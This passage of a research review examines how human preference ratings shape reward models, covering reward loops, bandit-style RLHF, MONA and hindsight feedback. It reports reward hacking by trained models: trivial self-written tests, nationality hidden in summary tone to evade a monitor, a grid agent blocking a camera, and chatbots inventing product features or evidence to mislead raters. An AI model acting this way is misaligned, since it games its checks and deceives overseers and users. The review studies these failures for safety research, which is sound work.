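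The term V\*(end) in the formula gives a segment anticipatory credit, which is credit for where it seems to be heading. The regret model makes this credit harmless by subtracting V\*(start), so a segment gains nothing from prospects that existed when it began. Whether people's scores are safe to add up therefore depends largely on whether people also subtract those earlier prospects.

### What people preferred in a delivery game

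Knox and colleagues built a game in which a van makes deliveries on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost 1 or 2 per move depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned the rules by playing and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

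The regret model clearly predicted these choices better than partial return did, though both models left most of the variation unexplained. The regret model's average prediction error (cross-entropy, where lower is better) was 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. It gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 56%, compared with about 54% for partial return.

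A more targeted test compared only pairs with the same difference in reward. People still tended to choose the segment whose prospects had improved, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3 (p < 0.0001), so they considered more than the reward already collected.

Knox and colleagues also fitted a model that weighted the starting value, the reward collected and the ending value separately. A rater who judges decisions, as the regret model describes, would have weights of −1, 1 and 1. A rater who credits prospects without subtracting the starting value would have weights of 0, 1 and 1. After scaling, people's weights were −0.53, 1 and 0.94, so they gave almost full credit for the position a segment reached but subtracted only about half the value of the position it started from. The model with separate weights also had a lower prediction error than the regret model (0.548 against 0.573).

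Knox and colleagues correctly point out that these weights are closer to regret than to partial return. But for loops, the weights fall midway between those of a safe rater and those of an unsafe one. If a rater scored single reasoning steps with the same weights, an empty step that starts and ends with a 0.7 chance of success would receive 0.94 × 0.7 − 0.53 × 0.7, or about 0.29. Ten such steps would add about 2.9 to the total. People may have found the starting positions harder to judge, which would have made that weight look smaller than it was. Either way, weights from three-move van journeys may not apply to text.

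The regret model was tested under difficult conditions. It assumes that people can tell good decisions from bad ones, but Knox and colleagues deliberately designed a game in which the best move was hard to find from most positions.

### Why optimal advantages can be added up

If people's preferences follow regret, most developers have been modeling them incorrectly, yet their methods work well. Knox and colleagues explained in 2023 how this could be.

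Both models compare segments by a sum, which is of reward under partial return and of the optimal advantage under regret. The standard procedure fits step-by-step scores so that their sums best explain people's choices. If those choices follow regret, the fitted scores approximate the optimal advantage, even though the developer calls them rewards.

Suppose the approximation is perfect and the developer trains a learner to maximise the total. No action scores above zero, so no policy can have a positive total. Every state also has at least one action that scores exactly zero, so a learner that always picks such an action totals zero. The best achievable value is therefore zero in every state, and the long-run value of an action under the mistaken reward is

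Q(s, a) = A\*(s, a) + γ × 0 = A\*(s, a)

The best action under the mistaken reward is the one with the highest optimal advantage, which is also the best action in the original task. The highest optimal advantage in every state is zero, so γ multiplies a future value of zero, and the developer's choice of discount factor doesn't change the best action. For the same reason, no loop can have a positive total reward. Potential-based shaping produces the same reward when it uses the optimal value as its potential.

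The learner may even benefit from the mistake, because each score already contains the information it needs to act well. In 100 simulated grid worlds, a standard learning algorithm learned faster from approximate advantages than from the true rewards. Skipping the summing and picking the action with the highest score at each point would still be simpler. Knox and colleagues call this acting greedily, and they interpret the usual training of chatbots as doing the same, with each reply treated as a separate bandit problem.

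The argument has a small gap in tasks that don't penalize delay. In the maths problem with γ = 1, an empty step leaves the best achievable chance of success at 0.9, so its optimal advantage is zero. A model that writes empty steps forever totals zero, the same as one that checks and then answers. Discounting at γ = 0.99 barely breaks the tie, since an empty step then scores about −0.009. The margin is much wider in a grid world that subtracts 1 point per move, where a pointless step away and back totals −2. Where only the final answer counts, a very small error in the scores can make padding worthwhile.

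### How errors bring the loop back

A learned score is never exactly the optimal advantage, and its maximum in a given state may be above or below zero. Knox and colleagues found that a learner that adds up such scores without discounting never finishes if any loop has a positive total. It always finishes if every loop has a negative total, even in a task where it would do better to carry on.

They tested this in 90 small grid worlds. In 60 of them the best policy was to finish, and in the other 30 it was to keep going forever. A simulated rater that followed the regret model supplied 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons of segments one or two moves long, with or without random errors, for a total of 1,080 runs. In each run, they compared a learner that always chose the move with the highest learned score with one that treated the scores as rewards to add up.

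The two learners performed equally well in all but 75 runs, so mistaking advantages for rewards usually did no harm in these worlds. In 73 of the 75, the best loop's total correctly predicted which learner would do better. In the other two, both were close to optimal.

The result is reassuring about simulated raters, which are built to follow the regret model, on grids of at most ten cells. It does not cover the half-subtracted starting values in the delivery game. A developer also can't predict the direction of the error, because Knox and colleagues did not find what determines the sign of the best loop. They warn against concluding that the standard method is safe, since it often leaves a learner with an arbitrary bias towards finishing or not finishing.

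One source of that bias is the arbitrary zero point of learned scores. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change comparisons between segments of equal length, but a learner that sums scores gains the constant at every step. In the traveller's task, a constant of 2 changes the score for each move from −1 to +1, so the best policy is never to arrive. If the scores are optimal advantages, a constant of just 0.1 gives a model a total of 10 for a hundred empty steps. A greedy learner is unaffected because the constant raises the score of every available action equally.

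In the delivery game, the first 1,437 human preferences came from pairs in which both segments had the same number of moves before any ending. The van trained on these preferences scored −12.7 with the partial return model and 0.999 with the regret model, on a scale where 0 is random movement and 1 is optimal. Knox and colleagues then collected more comparisons solely to help the partial return model, including pairs in which one segment ended earlier than the other. With the full set, both models led to near-optimal driving.

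Fitting the regret model directly avoids the problem because a constant that changes which actions are best also changes every segment's regret, and therefore the preferences the model predicts. But the developer must re-estimate the optimal values each time the reward changes during fitting. This is feasible on a grid, but Knox and colleagues acknowledge that it remains a research problem for language models.

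Developers have two easier ways to repair the scores. They can extend some segments past the end of the episode and fix the reward there at zero, which gives the scores a reference point. In 30 simulated worlds, this moved the highest learned score in each state closer to zero, though not all the way. They can also subtract the highest score in each state from all the scores there. This removed the difference between the two learners in all 90 small worlds, but it requires finding the highest-scoring action, which for a language model would mean searching through every possible reply.

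### Skipping the reward, and the test on text

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) avoids the sum by never producing a reward. It relies on a result from a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied. In that setting, the policy's own probabilities reveal the optimal advantage. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) gives the relationship as

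A\*(s, a) = α log [π\*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

where π\* is the optimal policy, π_ref is a reference policy and α is a constant. If the trained policy is more likely than the reference to take an action, the action has a positive advantage, and if it is less likely, a negative one. The developer puts this expression into the regret formula and adjusts the policy until it predicts people's preferences. This is ordinary supervised learning, with no reward model and no search for the highest total.

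The method also removes the arbitrary constant, because the probabilities of all possible actions must sum to 1, so training can't raise every score at once. But it doesn't correct errors in the rater's judgment. If people prefer segments that look promising, the policy learns to produce them, though there is no running total it can increase by repeating them.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) introduces RePO, a training method that scores a response by its negative regret. The stated reason is that human feedback is "inherently prospective and counterfactual", meaning that people compare a response with what the model could have written. That is plausible, but a rater can imagine a better response without subtracting the value of the starting point.

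*SP3O* (2026) objects that the regret model asks too much of raters, who would have to know or estimate the advantage of each action. It proposes a model between partial return and regret that includes a version of the action value Q. This model assumes only that raters understand what is likely to follow under the policy they are judging. That seems a fairer description of someone reading half a proof, who may sense whether it will work but not know the best next line. However, the model gives less assurance against loops, because an action value includes the prospects the learner already had. If a developer treated these values as rewards and added them up, an empty step in a promising proof would earn credit for those prospects again.

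Most comparisons of text can't show which description is right. Raters usually see two responses to the same prompt, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) shows that the starting value then cancels out of the difference in regret. Raters will therefore make the same choices whether they subtract it or ignore it. If both responses also end the episode and have predictable results, regret and partial return predict the same choices.

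The problem of the arbitrary constant is worse when raters compare single responses to a shared prompt, because the scores for each prompt can have a different constant and still fit the data perfectly. A reward model that has learned optimal advantages and one that has learned the chance of success would rank the responses in every such comparison the same way, but only the advantages are safe to add up over a conversation. A developer therefore can't tell from good accuracy on held-out preferences which of the two the reward model has learned.

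To tell whether raters judge decisions or credit prospects, a researcher would need to compare steps taken from different starting points. Suppose one step lowers a strong solution's best chance of success from 0.95 to 0.8, and another keeps a weak solution's at 0.5. A rater who judges decisions would prefer the second step because it didn't lower the chance of success, while a rater who credits prospects would prefer the first because 0.8 is still higher than 0.5.

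## The view that scoring one whole response at a time removes the danger

The bandit formulation gives each response one score and never adds scores together. A developer who uses it can therefore avoid reward loops without knowing whether raters judge a model's decisions or its prospects of success. But the model can still exploit the score for a single response, and it gets no reward for planning beyond that response.

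### One prompt, one response, one score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers trained a reward model on people's comparisons, then ran reinforcement learning in a "bandit environment". The language model receives a random customer prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends.

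The return for a response y to a prompt x is therefore the score r(x, y). In the earlier example, ten empty steps raised a solution's summed score from 2.15 to 9.15. If an accurate rater instead scores each version once, at the end, both get 0.95. A model that stops after the empty steps gets 0.7, so finishing is now the better choice. If the scale stops at 1, padding a solution that already scores 0.95 can add at most 0.05.

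Reward models usually output a score with no such fixed ceiling. If every extra paragraph raised the score by the same amount, the model could keep gaining reward by lengthening its response, which would recreate the loop within a single score. With a ceiling, the gains from padding have to shrink.

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which can make the single score look like a long sequence of rewards. Knox and colleagues call this a common source of confusion. The user sees only the finished response, so the response is one action. The training algorithm splits the choice of that action into many small choices, but the rewards for them are

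0, 0, 0, …, 0, r(x, y)

Without discounting between tokens, the return from any token onwards is r(x, y), the score for the whole response. Training can still make an early sentence more likely because the response scored well. But a repeated passage earns zero each time, so the model can't accumulate reward by repeating it before the response ends. Developers commonly subtract a penalty at each token when the model drifts from its earlier behaviour. On average this penalty never adds reward, so the model can't accumulate reward from it by repeating a passage either.

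So the discount factor of 0 applies only between turns of a conversation. Across the tokens of a single reply, the model can still learn to plan for the score at the end.

### What a single score leaves open

Suppose a model can't solve a problem. It can say where it got stuck, which a rater scores at 0.4, or write a confident proof with a hidden gap, which the rater scores at 0.8. Training favours the flawed proof. The model gains the undeserved extra 0.4 only once per response, but it can do so on every hard problem.

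Longer conversations add a different error. Suppose a user asks for help with a spreadsheet that gives wrong totals. If the model patches the visible cell, the user is pleased and the reply scores 0.9, but the fault returns and the next reply scores only 0.3. If the model first asks which figures are correct, that reply scores 0.6 and the next can score 0.95. The two scores add up to 1.2 for the patch and 1.55 for the question. When training weights the second score by γ, the model learns to ask the question if γ is above about 0.46, but at γ = 0 it learns to patch the cell.

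A far-sighted rater could correct this by scoring the question higher than the patch. Here, training can account for later results only through such anticipatory credit, which causes the trouble when a developer adds up scores.

Scoring each turn separately doesn't rule out repetitive behaviour. If a rater prefers promises to results, and gives 0.8 to a reply that announces a thorough plan but 0.7 to finished, imperfect work, the model will announce a plan, and it may announce another at the next turn. The repetition itself earns nothing extra, but on each turn an announcement scores higher than finishing. A rater who forecasts accurately avoids this by scoring the finished solution at 0.95 and the empty step at 0.7.

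### The missing reason for ignoring later turns

Knox and colleagues object that developers of conversational systems never justified setting γ to 0, which ignores future rewards. They call it "an unexplained decision" that contradicts the usual purpose of a reward function in a multi-step task, which is to score the whole sequence by adding up the rewards at each step. They add that reinforcement learning would be much easier than it is if setting γ to 0 were generally harmless.

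The preference data give no reason to choose one discount factor, γ, over another. Raters compare single responses, so there are no later responses to discount. A developer who assumes γ = 0 and one who assumes γ = 0.99 will learn the same reward model from the same comparisons, even though the best policy for a conversation may differ between the two.

Knox and colleagues then offer a defence. If raters judge by regret, the learned scores approximate optimal advantages, for which the choice of γ doesn't matter. The developer's code stays the same and only its interpretation changes.

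The defence also holds under a weaker assumption. With γ = 0, the model chooses only among replies to the same prompt, so subtracting the same starting value from all of them can't change their order. In the spreadsheet case, a rater who reports long-run prospects gives the question 1.55 and the patch 1.2, while a rater who reports optimal advantages gives them 0 and −0.35, so both raters favour the question. The half-subtracted starting values in the delivery game would therefore do no harm here.

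The defence does require raters to consider later turns. A rater who looks only at the reply on the screen gives the patch 0.9 and the question 0.6, and training on those scores will favour the patch however they are interpreted. Raters also have to forecast how well this model will handle the rest of the conversation. If they assume perfect play on every later turn, as in the definition of the optimal advantage, they may reward an ambitious opening that the model can't follow through on.

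### A short-sighted learner with a far-sighted overseer

*MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), makes this division of labour deliberate. It proposes that the learner should optimise one step at a time and that an overseer should supply all the foresight.

The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high return from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work, such as tampering with a test and then passing it. It does not address single-step reward hacking, in which one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot flatters a user.

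Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise the discounted return. For an action aᵢ in state sᵢ, MONA instead maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer is meant to give credit for expected progress before the results are in.

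To train a language model this way, the developer lets it run through a whole task and then cuts the record into single steps. Each step gets its own reward plus its approval, and the training algorithm treats it as a complete episode, so a reward at step two can never make the action at step one more likely. Training therefore favors a finishing step with an approval of 0.95 over an empty step with 0.7, however many times the model could have repeated the empty step.

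Farquhar and colleagues prove a related result with causal diagrams. A learner has an incentive to control something if a path runs from the learner's action, through that thing, to a reward that training maximises. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state to every later reward. Under MONA, they stop at the current state and its two rewards. The model still has an incentive to win approval now, which it can do by misleading the overseer.

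### Three tests with the same rewards

The experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks the team built to make multi-step hacking possible. The two language model tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, and both training methods received the same rewards. The methods differed only in whether a later reward could affect an earlier action.

In the first task, the model turned a description of a programming problem into ten tests, then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of Gemini scored each test for being valid and correct, but its instructions did not mention whether the tests covered the problem, so ten copies of one correct test would earn full marks. The code's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer because it already solved such problems too well for training to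 show any improvement.

After about 500 training steps, the model given ordinary training had begun writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. Later, it settled on repeating a single test and submitting code that returned a constant. Across ten runs per method, ordinary training earned more of the measured reward, but MONA did better on held-out tests of whether the code worked.

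The weights help explain why the ordinary learner stopped writing good tests. The score for the tests counted one-tenth as much as the score for the code, so a learner that adds the two together loses little by writing poor tests that make the code easy. A learner that treats the steps separately can't offset a low test score with a higher code score.

It is less obvious why MONA didn't produce trivial tests anyway, since the rubric allowed them. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, a core contributor to MONA, said he thought the main reason was that the model judge, although told to check correctness, was also somewhat biased towards more comprehensive tests. Without that bias, he added, training would have put no pressure on the model to abandon its initial habits. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Filan was not fully persuaded, since trivial tests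 are also the shortest and simplest to write. In this experiment, the short horizon removed the incentive to write bad tests, but the judge's mild preference for comprehensive ones probably also helped prevent them.

A single-step hack also remained, in which the model sometimes wrote code that listed the expected test inputs and returned the matching answers one by one. MONA does not protect against this, and the researchers relied on the penalty for long code to suppress it.

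In the second task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct label every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

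The ordinary learner exceeded that limit while receiving almost no penalty from the monitor. It had learned to write more negative summaries for English applicants, whom the labels rejected, than for Welsh ones. When the researchers swapped only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. MONA stayed near 0.4, and the swap did not affect it. The pattern held across five runs of each method.

This is good evidence for cutting the link between steps, but we can learn little from it about approval. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results hardly changed. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

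The third task, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid in which an agent pushes a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. The agent earned 1 for each box and lost 0.01 for each move. The overseer's approval came from the value function of a policy that did the task as intended, with varying amounts of random noise.

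The agent did not learn to block the camera with a horizon of one step, but it did so more and more often as the horizon grew. Noisier approval made the agent worse at the task, though even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking. Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. MONA also removed the hack from one agent that started with a policy of always blocking the camera.

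*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the main contrast. The agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and in 0.0% under MONA with an ideal overseer. The zero is less impressive than it looks, because such an overseer's approval comes from a solution that already does what the designer wants, and developers of language models have no such solution.

The three tasks test whether an early step can set up a later payoff, and none contains a reward loop in the strict sense. MONA's formula implies that it also prevents loops, and these experiments add little to that argument. Ordinary training doesn't always find a multi-step scheme. In a fourth environment, which Farquhar and colleagues left out of their main results, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They could have earned more by taking turns to win at a nominal price. Agents under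 ordinary training tried this kind of cooperation but settled on the same competitive bidding as agents trained with MONA.

### When the overseer's forecast carries the hack

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan application experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring each step by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and using the result as the score. The model again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the frozen copy's decisions responded to tone and the score rewarded the summary directly. The model still optimized only for the immediate score, but the overseer's score now included the later reward.

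For this reason, they require approval to reflect how good a step seems to the overseer, not what actually happened afterwards. This rules out several automatic ways of producing step scores. They describe a range of options between full independence from outcomes and none:

- The overseer asks whether the step would help them finish the task themselves. This is among the safest choices and the most restrictive.
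- The overseer judges how useful the step will be if the model carries on, without seeing what it does next. The two language model experiments used approval of this kind.
- A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the judgement. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, without mentioning that the method is unacceptable.
- The overseer or the model completes the task in a simulator, and the result sets the approval.
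- The overseer waits for the real outcome and passes it back, which is ordinary reinforcement learning under another name.

Filan said the danger arises when an overseer knows enough to tell that a step leads to high reward, but not enough to tell that the route is bad. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high reward from a hack won't reward the step that prepares it, and neither will one who foresees both the high reward and how the model will get it. Lindner agreed, but he thought the dangerous case was less likely than either of the other two.

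Richard Ngo raised a similar objection to short-sighted training in 2020. In Filan's retelling, a model is writing a book, and a person reads the first paragraph and imagines how the rest will go. If the imagined book is propaganda but the reader likes it or expects it to sell, the first paragraph gets a high score and the model learns to write openings that set up such books. Lindner accepted that the best policy under MONA could still be a harmful long-term plan, but he argued that training is much less likely to arrive at one because each small change must win approval on its own merits.

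That answer is persuasive for elaborate schemes, which usually look odd at the first step. It is weaker for apparent progress, because a promising opening looks good at once and a rater who rewards it is applying MONA as intended. The method then relies on the rater to tell real promise from apparent promise.

Lengthening the horizon can also bring the loop back, depending on how the developer does it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* writes the objective as a sum of approvals over the next h steps. With h = 1, this is ordinary MONA. With h = 2 and no discounting, an empty step followed by a finishing step again scores higher than finishing immediately. The learner faces the same choice at the next step, so it keeps putting off finishing. Farquhar and colleagues' formula for longer horizons counts approval only once, at the end of the window, so the model can't accumulate it.

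### The cost of relying on the overseer's foresight

A model trained with MONA can't learn from the outcome that a strange early step was good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be excellent. AlphaGo could learn such moves because winning at Go is a perfectly specified reward. Under MONA, an overseer who didn't foresee the move's advantage would have withheld approval.

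The loss need not be total. If the approval equals the value of continuing with an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because at each point it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. If the approval equals the optimal value, MONA finds the optimal policy. Lindner argued that people can recognise good work they could not have produced, and gave the example of a research proposal he would endorse but would never have thought of.

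Filan, who follows computer Go, questioned the famous example. Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, although they didn't see why it was best. He thought human players could learn to appreciate many of the programs' unusual moves by looking about ten moves ahead, in a game that typically lasts 200. He suggested training a Go program using a strong amateur's judgement as the approval signal, to measure how far the program could surpass its overseer. That experiment would be a better test of how much performance MONA gives up than the three tasks are. The measured reward in those tasks was faulty by design, so MONA's true performance was better than ordinary training's.

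Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks they thought developers could probably still detect and patch. They also stress that it offers no guarantee, because a model may take a step that wins approval now and happens to set up a hack later. Looking further ahead doesn't always increase reward. They construct a small decision problem in which a learner that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

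### When the protection holds

How much a single score protects against depends on the size of the step it covers. If an agent spends hours editing files and running tests and then receives one score for the result, it collects no rewards along the way, so there is no reward loop. But when the whole run counts as one response, training still credits the agent's early actions for the final score, and weakening a test can raise that score, as it did in the programming task.

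A model can't profit from a reward loop if all of these hold:

- Each score affects only the response or step that earned it. Either the episode has one score, or γ is 0 between scored steps.
- Nothing smaller inside the response, such as a single reasoning step, earns a positive reward of its own.
- The score has a ceiling, so that more padding can't keep raising it.

Removing the incentive to prepare a hack over several steps takes three further conditions:

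- Each scored step is short enough for the rater to assess properly.
- The score reflects the rater's own forecast and not the observed result, whether that result comes from the real task, a simulator or a frozen model.
- Nobody who contributes to the forecast foresees the payoff from a bad plan while missing, or failing to report, what makes it bad.

The model will behave well over a whole conversation only if raters also rank the replies to each prompt by their long-run results. For example, they must score finished work above a convincing promise to finish it.

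## Whether human raters of language models credit apparent progress

Raters can score finished work above a convincing promise only if the developer's question allows it. Some developers ask raters only whether a step is correct, while others explicitly ask them to credit progress.

### What developers ask labellers to reward

OpenAI published the labelling instructions for PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels on single steps of model-written maths solutions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes a positive step in its main text as "correct and reasonable". In the appendix, a positive step must also be appropriate and easy to check, and must make progress towards the solution. A step that meets every requirement except progress is neutral, and any other step is negative.

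The full instructions for the second phase of labelling, which produced about 95% of the labels, call the ratings Great, Okay and Bad. A Great step is something a smart person might reasonably try. OpenAI wanted models to learn to recover from failed attempts, so a step in the wrong direction can still be Great unless it is obviously a dead end right away. Restating an earlier step or adding "Good job!" is only Okay. Labellers knew the correct final answer but had no worked solution to compare with, so OpenAI was asking them to credit steps that, in their own judgment, appeared to make progress.

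The instructions also contain a rule against stalling. In one example, the problem is to find the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and a solution might start by listing the last digits of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Labellers should rate the early lines Great because they help reveal the pattern, but switch to Okay somewhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰, because by then the solution is delaying the key observation. A step that makes the solution go in circles is Bad.

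Labellers who follow this rule stop rewarding repetition. The dataset stores the labels as +1, 0 and −1. Ten empty steps would add nothing to a sum of these labels, but they added 7.0 when the rater was forecasting success. A model could still collect extra reward by splitting one useful step into several small ones, or by trying one plausible dead end after another.

The protection also disappears if a developer merges the neutral and positive labels. Lightman and colleagues merged them when scoring whole solutions, because their reward model then picked a correct solution for 78.2% of test problems, compared with 77.4% when neutral counted as negative. The merger was harmless there because they multiplied the probabilities for the steps, and an extra step can't raise a product of probabilities. They also didn't use the scores for reinforcement learning. A developer who added up the merged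 labels would reward every correct but empty step.

Labellers seem able to recognise such steps. In the smaller first phase, they rated several candidates for each next step, and the solution continued from one marked positive, or from a neutral one if there were no positives. Lightman and colleagues report that solutions often got stuck in endless runs of steps that sounded reasonable but made "frustratingly slow progress", and that labellers had marked neutral rather than positive.

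It is less clear how consistently the labellers separated useful steps from useless ones, because OpenAI's quality checks only tested whether they caught incorrect steps. The instructions also describe the boundary as fuzzy. For example, writing out the definition of n! could be rated Great as a first move or Okay as a statement of the obvious.

*VersaPRM* (2025), which extends step scoring beyond maths, uses nearly the same criteria as OpenAI, but other projects use different ones. In *ToolComp* (2025), a benchmark for models that use several tools, annotators marked a step correct if it was a reasonable action towards the final answer, so correctness depended partly on how promising the step was. Annotators for *AutoPRM* (2024) looked only for the first significant error, meaning a step that is wrong or that rules out the correct answer unless the model revises it. They counted every earlier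 step as correct, whether or not it helped.

Rating instructions are evidence of what developers want, but raters may give apparent progress more or less credit than instructed. A researcher can test whether expected success affects a rating by asking raters for it before they know the outcome and again afterwards.

### The same advice before and after a purchase

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, asked 200 online participants to shop with help from a chatbot. Each participant needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot had the full specifications, but participants could learn about features only by asking it. They decided whether to buy, then rated the service from 1 to 5. Next, buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

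Half the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, which the rater gives at the end of the conversation. The other half used one trained on hindsight feedback, which the rater gives after seeing a simulated purchase and its result. During training, Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and gave the ratings. The researchers also calculated each participant's true utility, which was −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, with the full 1 for the cheapest suitable one.

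| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Rate of returned purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the early rating barely predicted how the purchase would go, and its correlation with true utility was not significant (p = 0.47).

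Participants gave this chatbot credit for purchases they expected to go well, which fits the definition of anticipatory credit. But they had been misinformed. In the conversations that Liang and colleagues reproduce, chatbots trained on immediate feedback claim that products have features they lack. A participant with the specifications could have rated the advice lower without waiting for the purchase. The drop from 3.74 to 2.65 therefore reflects both anticipation and false beliefs about the products, and the design can't separate the two.

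Before the outcome, the participants rated both chatbots almost the same, so they did not prefer the one that overpromised either. They failed to penalise false promises, which is a weaker finding than if they had rewarded them.

The simulated customer did reward them. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B by reinforcement learning on immediate feedback, its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight feedback, the rating was 0.41 and the utility 0.18. These ratings came from a language model, not people. Liang and colleagues compared the model's choices with people's in ten scenarios, each with 30 participants, and it chose the same shop as the majority in all ten. This agreement is encouraging, but ten scenarios are few, and the majority choice doesn't show how much individual raters disagreed.

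Their explanation concerns whose beliefs go into the forecast. In simplified form, they distinguish

Foresight value = E[utility, given what the user believes after the conversation]

Hindsight value = E[utility, given the simulator's picture of the world]

A chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing what the user believes, but it can't raise the hindsight value this way if the developer keeps the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The simulator's mistakes then matter less, because the chatbot can't influence them. When the researchers replaced the large simulator with the small model they were training, true utility was still positive, at 0.12.

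Liang and colleagues also prove that a rater's choices approach the ideal ones as the rater sees more of what follows. Their theorem bounds the error of a rater who counts only the rewards shown so far. Such a rater errs by ignoring later consequences, not by forecasting them too optimistically, so the theorem gives little support to the explanation based on anticipation.

Training with hindsight seems to conflict with MONA, whose designers warned against letting outcomes, real or simulated, determine approval, but the two methods address different faults. Hindsight helps when a model can mislead raters about consequences, while MONA's restriction stops a bad plan from earning credit merely because it worked. A failure in the shopping study shows why that restriction matters. A chatbot trained with hindsight told a customer that only a $950 dishwasher had adjustable racks, although a $770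 one had them too. The customer bought a machine that met the requirement and never learned about the cheaper one, so the outcome looked good despite the false claim.

### Approval of wrong answers

Raters can also overvalue work when they aren't forecasting anything. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied people judging finished answers. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

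In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The raters were 35 freelancers, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and compared the same model before and after reinforcement learning. They paid raters more for correct judgements.

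They trained on three rewards. Two were reward models for the reading task, one fitted to judgements of similar arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. The third, for programming, went to programs that passed the problem's two simplest tests, which imitated the few simple tests that raters tended to write.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before training | After training |
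|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The raters didn't become lazier either. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

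Raters judged only whether these final outputs were correct, so the study shows that they misjudged correctness, not that they gave credit for expected progress. Style contributed to the errors on the reading task, where the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. A preference for polished outputs can't explain the programming result, because the trained model's code was harder to read. Raters had to rely on their own tests, which the faulty programs passed.

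The reading task was also very hard for the raters. Even before reinforcement learning, they misjudged 41 to 43% of the outputs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Raters with more time might be much harder to fool.

Later work has weakened the study's main conclusion. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and experiments and concluded that major bugs may explain a significant part of the results. The bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they corrected these problems in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. In a forum version of the critique, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, they still accept that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people,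 and say this has happened in production systems.

Their objections are more about how the models were trained than how people rated the outputs. The ratings still suggest that hurried raters miss certain kinds of error. But the experiments are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to produce those errors until someone repeats them with sound training code. A single failed replication doesn't settle whether it does so in the other settings.

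### Moves that pay off later

Raters can also give too little anticipatory credit, as when they prefer a quick patch to a clarifying question that would have led to a working spreadsheet. Clarifying questions are the natural test of this because they delay the answer and help only once the user has replied.

Zhang, Knox and Choi proposed a remedy in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024). They trained models on double-turn preferences, which are based on both the model's reply and the turn after it. These models did better on question-answering tasks than models trained on standard single-turn labels. The training didn't simply reward questions, since it could also teach a model to decide when one was worth asking.

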